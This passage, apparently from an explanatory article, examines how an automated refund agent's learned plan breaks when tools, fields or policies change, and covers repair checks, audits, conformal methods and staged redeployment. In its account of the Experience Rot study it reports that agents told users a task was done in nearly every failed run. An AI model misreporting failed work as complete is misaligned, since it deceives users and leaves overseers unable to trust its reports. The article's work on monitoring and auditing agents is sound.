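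| The shop's policy now requires a fraud check before payment | Pays without the check | No | A comparison of policy versions |
| Split payments rise from 1% to 10% of automatic runs | Handles each kind of request as before, so more runs fail | Only if the score tells split payments apart | A count of each kind of request |

The switch to cents passes every format check, because 38 is still a valid number, and stays within the shop's limits on refund size. The confidence for the cracked kettle remains 0.97, because the message and order record look the same as before. If 900 requests a day run automatically, the shop makes 900 wrong refunds a day, which cost $36,000 at $40 each.

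The new fraud check is just as hard to detect. Every call is valid, the right customer gets the right amount, and the confidence is still 0.97. But every automatic run now fails, because it skips the check and the shop counts a run as successful only if every required step took place.

### Renamed fields and extra tools

In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) tested changes that leave a tool's function the same, which they call interface drift. They had the small model Qwen3.5-9B write tool calls for 300 tasks from group conversations and 200 from a standard function-calling test. They then added outdated examples to the tools' descriptions, renamed or reordered fields, and added tools that resembled the right one.

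On the conversation tasks, renaming and reordering fields lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, while adding a similar tool lowered it by 4.7. By contrast, extra tools don't affect a learned plan that runs as ordinary code, because its calls are fixed, but a single renamed field can break every run.

One repair method first uses a program to compare each tool call with the tool's current definition. If the call has a missing field or the wrong structure, the model receives a list of the errors and one chance to correct them. If the call names no tool, the model first has to choose one.

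| | Conversation tasks | Function-calling tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after the changes | 71.7% | 58.0% |
| Accuracy with repair | 81.3% | 80.5% |
| Failures caused by the changes that repair fixed | 19 of 22 | 33 of 45 |

Repair broke none of the calls the model had got right before the changes. In separate runs, asking the model again raised accuracy by only one or two points, so most of the gain came from the list of errors. Repair increased token use by 33% on the conversation tasks and 47% on the others. The refund shop could run the same check before the plan's payment call and send any mismatch to the deliberating agent.

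The check works well here partly because no field's meaning changed. Of the 67 failures the changes caused, 65 were invalid or incomplete calls that a program could recognize. The check would not detect a valid call that refunded the wrong amount, such as 38 cents.

### When an agent remembers the old tool

A deliberating agent can also repeat an outdated call if it has seen that call work. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a small calendar, task list and mail service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. Six models completed a task on one version, then a similar task on either the same version or the other. A third group of runs had no earlier task. When a call used the old form, the service accepted it without an error but didn't do what the agent intended.

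| | No earlier task | Earlier task on the current version | Earlier task on the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation omits what a number means | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete documentation | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

These success rates help to explain why renaming did so little damage in the test by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, whose model had not used the old fields in an earlier task. In Xu and colleagues' test, agents with outdated experience often copied their old call even when the definition they were given listed the new field. More experience made this worse, and with complete documentation, success fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten. In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done.

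Announcing the update raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation raised it to 99% when it appeared next to the request, but to only 25% when the documentation didn't explain the number. Telling the agent to read back the stored result and correct any mismatch raised success in both situations, to 91% and 69%, but it took more than twice as many model calls as a run with up-to-date experience.

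This is a problem for the handover described earlier, because after a tool change, the record of the plan's run given to the deliberating agent contains the outdated call. The shop should attach the current tool definition to the request and have the agent read back the result. But the agent can only do this after a payment is made, so the shop should also test the payment step on its own order each morning. If a $38 test refund arrives as 38 cents, the shop can stop the plan before the error affects any customers.

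Training a procedure into a model doesn't avoid the problem. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) gives examples of trained models that kept calling an old tool after a new one had replaced it. Changes to live tools can also disrupt agents that have no stored plan. In *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), updates to tool servers mostly lowered performance, because agents that had worked steadily switched to error-prone trial and error.

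### Wrong results that look valid

Tools can also return plausible but wrong data. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent slightly wrong queries to 15 public research databases. Eleven accepted at least one without returning an error, for example by ignoring a misnamed filter. One count came back 691 times too large.

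SilentGuard tests results against rules that any correct answer must satisfy. For example, the number of records that match a condition plus the number that don't must equal the total. In a simulated catalog with hidden faults, seven open models gave wrong answers in 74.0% of runs. Warning the models that a result had failed the test reduced this only to 70.1%, but withholding the result reduced it to 1.7%. Agents then mostly answered that the count could not be determined, so withholding results prevented errors without completing many more tasks. On new kinds of fault, some of which produced results that satisfied the rules, 24.5% of answers were still wrong.

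The refund shop can use a similar rule. After a full refund, the order's refundable balance should be zero. The kettle order would still show $37.62, so the program should stop all further payments instead of warning an agent.

### Treating an outdated skill as a broken contract

A company with many learned plans also needs to know which ones a given change affects. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies this for skills, which are written procedures that agents reuse. Its monitor, SkillGuard, lists the outside facts that appear in a skill, such as web addresses, software versions and field names, and identifies which of them the skill depends on. For example, a skill depends on a version number in an installation command but not on the same number in a comment. The facts a skill depends on form its contract, and SkillGuard raises an alarm only when a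 change breaks that contract.

DriftBench, a benchmark built to test this, has 880 pairs of skills and possible changes. In 281 pairs, the change makes the skill outdated. A language model proposed 174 of these changes, and the other 107 came from real software updates. The remaining 599 pairs contain no change, a formatting change, or a change to a value that the skill doesn't depend on.

SkillGuard raised no false alarms on those 599 pairs. With the best of five language models, it found 76% of the harmful changes it was tested on, but only 24% with the weakest. Checks that tested every address and version, whatever its role, found 30% and had a false alarm rate of 40%. In a scan of 49 real skills, SkillGuard flagged 12 of the 22 known to be outdated and missed the other ten. It also flagged two more, which a later review found were outdated as well.

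Showing a model the broken contract also helps it repair an outdated skill. The model succeeded in 78% of cases when it received the contract and in 10% when it was told only that the skill was outdated. With a plain description of the change, it succeeded in 60% of cases, which was not significantly different from 78% in this small test.

SkillGuard was weakest at detecting changes other than one value replacing another. In one small sample, it found all eight changed addresses and version numbers, but only three of five changes to data structures. It could miss a new fraud check, because a new step need not contradict anything in the plan. The refund plan's contract should therefore include the version of the policy that the plan follows, so that any amendment to the policy breaks the contract until someone has compared the plan with the amended policy.

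### New rules and required steps

An agent can't tell from the facts of a case that the rule for deciding it has changed. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) gives an example in which an account is suspected of abusing a referral scheme. The old rule required no action, but an amended rule required closing the account on the same facts.

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial company that had this problem in live operation. Its compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but the agent kept applying the old rule while the new policy awaited human approval. Internal auditors found the mistake, which the agent's monitoring had missed. The company now sends affected cases to a person while a new version of the policy awaits approval.

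Giving an agent the new policy doesn't guarantee that it will follow every step. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested a policy that required agents to offer a time extension and then a credit before paying a refund. Agents retrieved the current policy in all but one trial, yet they recorded the credit offer in only 14 to 20 of every 30 trials, depending on the system. The shop should therefore make the payment tool require a reference number from the fraud check, so that the outdated plan fails with an error instead of paying.

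Compiling a written workflow helps an agent follow its steps more reliably, but doesn't keep those steps up to date. In *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) turned written procedures into programs in which each step declares its inputs and outputs. They took medical referral cases that both the written and compiled versions had handled correctly, then made some model requests fail or forced the agent to shorten its working record. The compiled version still solved every case, while the written version fell to 80% under the strongest disturbance. The full set had only 25 cases, and none of the disturbances changed a tool or a required step. A refund procedure compiled before a fraud check was introduced would keep performing the old steps and skip the new check.

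### Why confidence can fail with the plan

A fitted confidence estimates P(success | x), the share of past runs with features x that succeeded. For a refund, x might include the wording of the request, the age of the order and the payment method. A change to tools or required steps can alter how often each x occurs (covariate shift) or how often runs with the same x succeed (concept shift).

The rise in split payments is a covariate shift, provided the plan handles each kind of request as well as before. The switch to cents and the new fraud check are concept shifts. The plan succeeded on 97% of past requests like the one for the cracked kettle. The new request has the same features, so it gets the same score, although its true chance of success is now zero.

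The plan and its confidence score share this weakness because both come from the same logs. The runs in those logs paid without a fraud check and succeeded, so the plan leaves the check out and the score rates such runs as likely to succeed. An error limit based on 300 clean runs has the same problem, since all 300 took place under the old rules.

A language model's stated confidence can change when the model receives new evidence. In Dip and colleagues' tests, stated confidence averaged 1.00 on runs without faults and 0.43 after a warning. But the warning came from a separate check, and the agents still usually reported the wrong number.

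### Reweighting old cases and adapting to new ones

Reweighting can correct for a covariate shift. Each old case receives the weight

w(x) = share of x among new requests ÷ share of x among old requests

Split payments have risen from 1% to 10% of automatic runs, so each split payment in the old data gets a weight of 10. Each ordinary refund gets a weight of 90/99, or about 0.91. With the failure rates used earlier, 20% for split payments and 0.5% for ordinary refunds, the estimated overall failure rate rises to 2.45%. Conformal prediction can use the same weights to set its cutoff.

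Reweighting requires a sample of new requests, but no new outcomes, and enough old cases of every kind. If the shop has checked 1,000 old runs, only about ten were split payments. Two failures among those ten are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 3% to 56%, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 6%. Reweighting can't account for a kind of request that never occurred before.

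Reweighting also assumes that split payments still fail as often as they used to, which only new outcomes can confirm. It doesn't correct for the switch to cents, because the requests look the same as before, so every weight stays at 1 and the estimated error rate doesn't change.

Adaptive conformal inference learns from outcomes as they arrive. Ordinary conformal prediction fixes the rate at which its sets may omit the right decision. The adaptive version adjusts that rate, α, after each case:

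new α = old α + γ × (target − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the set omitted the right decision and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the size of the adjustment. With a target of 0.10 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger and sends more requests to people. Each correct set raises α by 0.001. If a new rule made every set wrong, α would fall from 0.10 to below zero after 12 cases. The system would then include every possible decision in each set and escalate every request.

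The method doesn't assume that new cases resemble old ones, but its guarantee covers only the long-run average. With these settings, the share of misses will be within 9.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 cases, and within 0.91 points after 10,000. The method also requires the right decision for each case. Reviewers supply this for escalated requests, but nobody does for automatic runs unless the shop checks them. If the shop assumed that every unchecked run was correct, α would rise and the gate would let more requests through while the plan was failing.

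### The blind spot created by the gate

The shop can learn only from the outcomes of requests that the gate lets through. Suppose the shop improves the plan so that it can handle split payments. Confidence for these requests stays low because the old plan failed on them, so the gate keeps blocking them and the shop never sees the new plan succeed.

In a shadow run, the plan works out what it would do while a person or a deliberating agent handles the real request. If reviewers already decide 100 refused requests a day, the shop can compare the plan's answers with theirs with almost no extra work. The reviewers shouldn't see the plan's answer before they decide. Because a shadow run can't make the payment, it won't reveal that the live payment tool has switched to cents.

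The shop needs to audit automatic runs at random. Complaints aren't a substitute, because customers who receive too little are more likely to write in than those who receive too much.

To estimate the plan's error rate on all requests, the shop has to weight the two sources by the number of requests each represents. Suppose that over 20 days it audits 5% of 18,000 automatic runs and finds 27 mistakes in 900, and that 400 of 2,000 shadow runs are wrong. Each audited run represents 20 automatic runs, so the estimate is (27 × 20 + 400) ÷ 20,000, or 4.7%. Pooling the checked runs without weights would give 14.7%, because refused requests are overrepresented among them.

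### How quickly audits notice a problem

With 900 automatic runs a day, auditing 5% means checking 45, which costs $180. The plan normally fails 3% of the time, so a day's audits find 1.35 wrong refunds on average. The shop decides to stop the plan if a day's audits find six or more.

| True failure rate | Wrong refunds expected in 45 audits | Chance of an alarm each day | Average wait for an alarm |
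|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (normal) | 1.35 | 0.2% | 460 days |
| 4% | 1.8 | 0.9% | 114 days |
| 20% | 9 | 91% | 1.1 days |

Audits therefore usually reveal a rise to 20% on the first day, by which time the shop has lost about $6,100 more than usual. This assumes that auditors recognize every wrong refund. If they recognize only 60%, the chance of an alarm on the first day falls to 46%. If nobody has told them about the new fraud check, they may never notice that it is missing.

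To detect a rise to 4%, the shop has to combine many days of audits. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise needs about 2,000 audits, which takes 44 days at 45 a day. In 2,000 audits, the shop would expect 60 wrong refunds at the normal rate and 80 at the higher one, and it would raise the alarm at 73. The wait would be longer if some of the 2,000 audited runs took place before the change.

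Over those 44 days, the extra mistakes would cost about $15,800, or $360 a day. To detect the rise within a week, the shop would need about 285 audits a day, which would cost $1,140. That is more than the extra mistakes would cost each day, so the shop may reasonably accept slow detection of small changes.

When a change breaks every run, when people audit runs matters more than how many they audit. If they audit 5% of runs immediately, the first check comes after 20 runs on average, for a loss of $800. If they wait until the next morning, the loss could reach $36,000.

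### Suspending the plan and bringing it back

Version checks can catch many changes before any run fails. When the shop learns a plan, it should save the tool definitions and policy version the plan relies on, and compare them with the current ones before each run. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls version tracking of stored tool use essential but says few systems have it. A version check can't detect a change that the tool's owner hasn't recorded, so the shop also needs the daily test refund and the audits.

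If a check fails, the shop has to decide whether to suspend the plan. At 900 requests a day, a deliberating agent that is right 95% of the time costs $2,250 a day, including the cost of its mistakes. The plan costs $1,080 a day when it works normally and $36,000 when every refund is wrong. Suspending it is worthwhile if the chance of a complete failure is above about 3.4%, provided the change doesn't also affect the agent. The shop should suspend the plan before investigating. If the change affects only split payments, the shop can suspend just that branch.

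During the suspension, the shop collects runs made under the new conditions and uses them to repair or relearn the affected steps. Retraining a small model can take less than an hour, but collecting enough correct new runs may take days. Storing steps by function can make it easier to replace a tool. *ToolLIFT* (You, Luo and colleagues, 2026) stores steps this way and, with one model, planned 3 to 5 percentage points more tasks correctly on unfamiliar sets of tools than the best alternative.

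*SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) tests a system that manages this kind of maintenance. Each step of a workflow has written instructions and may also have code, with checks before and after it runs. If the code fails a check, an agent follows the written instructions for that step. The system learned workflows on one version of GitLab, a website for managing software projects, and reused them on two later versions. Its success rate was within two percentage points of the rate it achieved by learning on the new version. The best of the other methods that reused past experience lost more than ten points.

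Repairs can also break cases that used to work. In a separate test on web tasks, this happened after 4.2% of repairs with SKILL.nb and 15 to 17% with the other methods. The refund shop should therefore update the correct answers for old requests to match the new rules, then replay those requests through the repaired plan. After that, it has to recalibrate the confidence on outcomes from after the change, because earlier outcomes came from a different procedure.

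The plan can return to automatic running in stages. It begins with shadow runs on every request, then handles 50 real requests a day, with a person checking each one before payment. If the shop wants 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of runs fail, it can allow at most 16 failures in 500 runs. This test takes ten days and costs $2,000, and a plan that fails 3% of the time will pass it about two times in three. The shop then raises the plan's share of requests in steps and audits more than 5% of its runs until the failure rate has stayed steady for several weeks. If one step keeps needing repairs, the shop can leave that step to an agent while code runs the rest, as SKILL.nb does.
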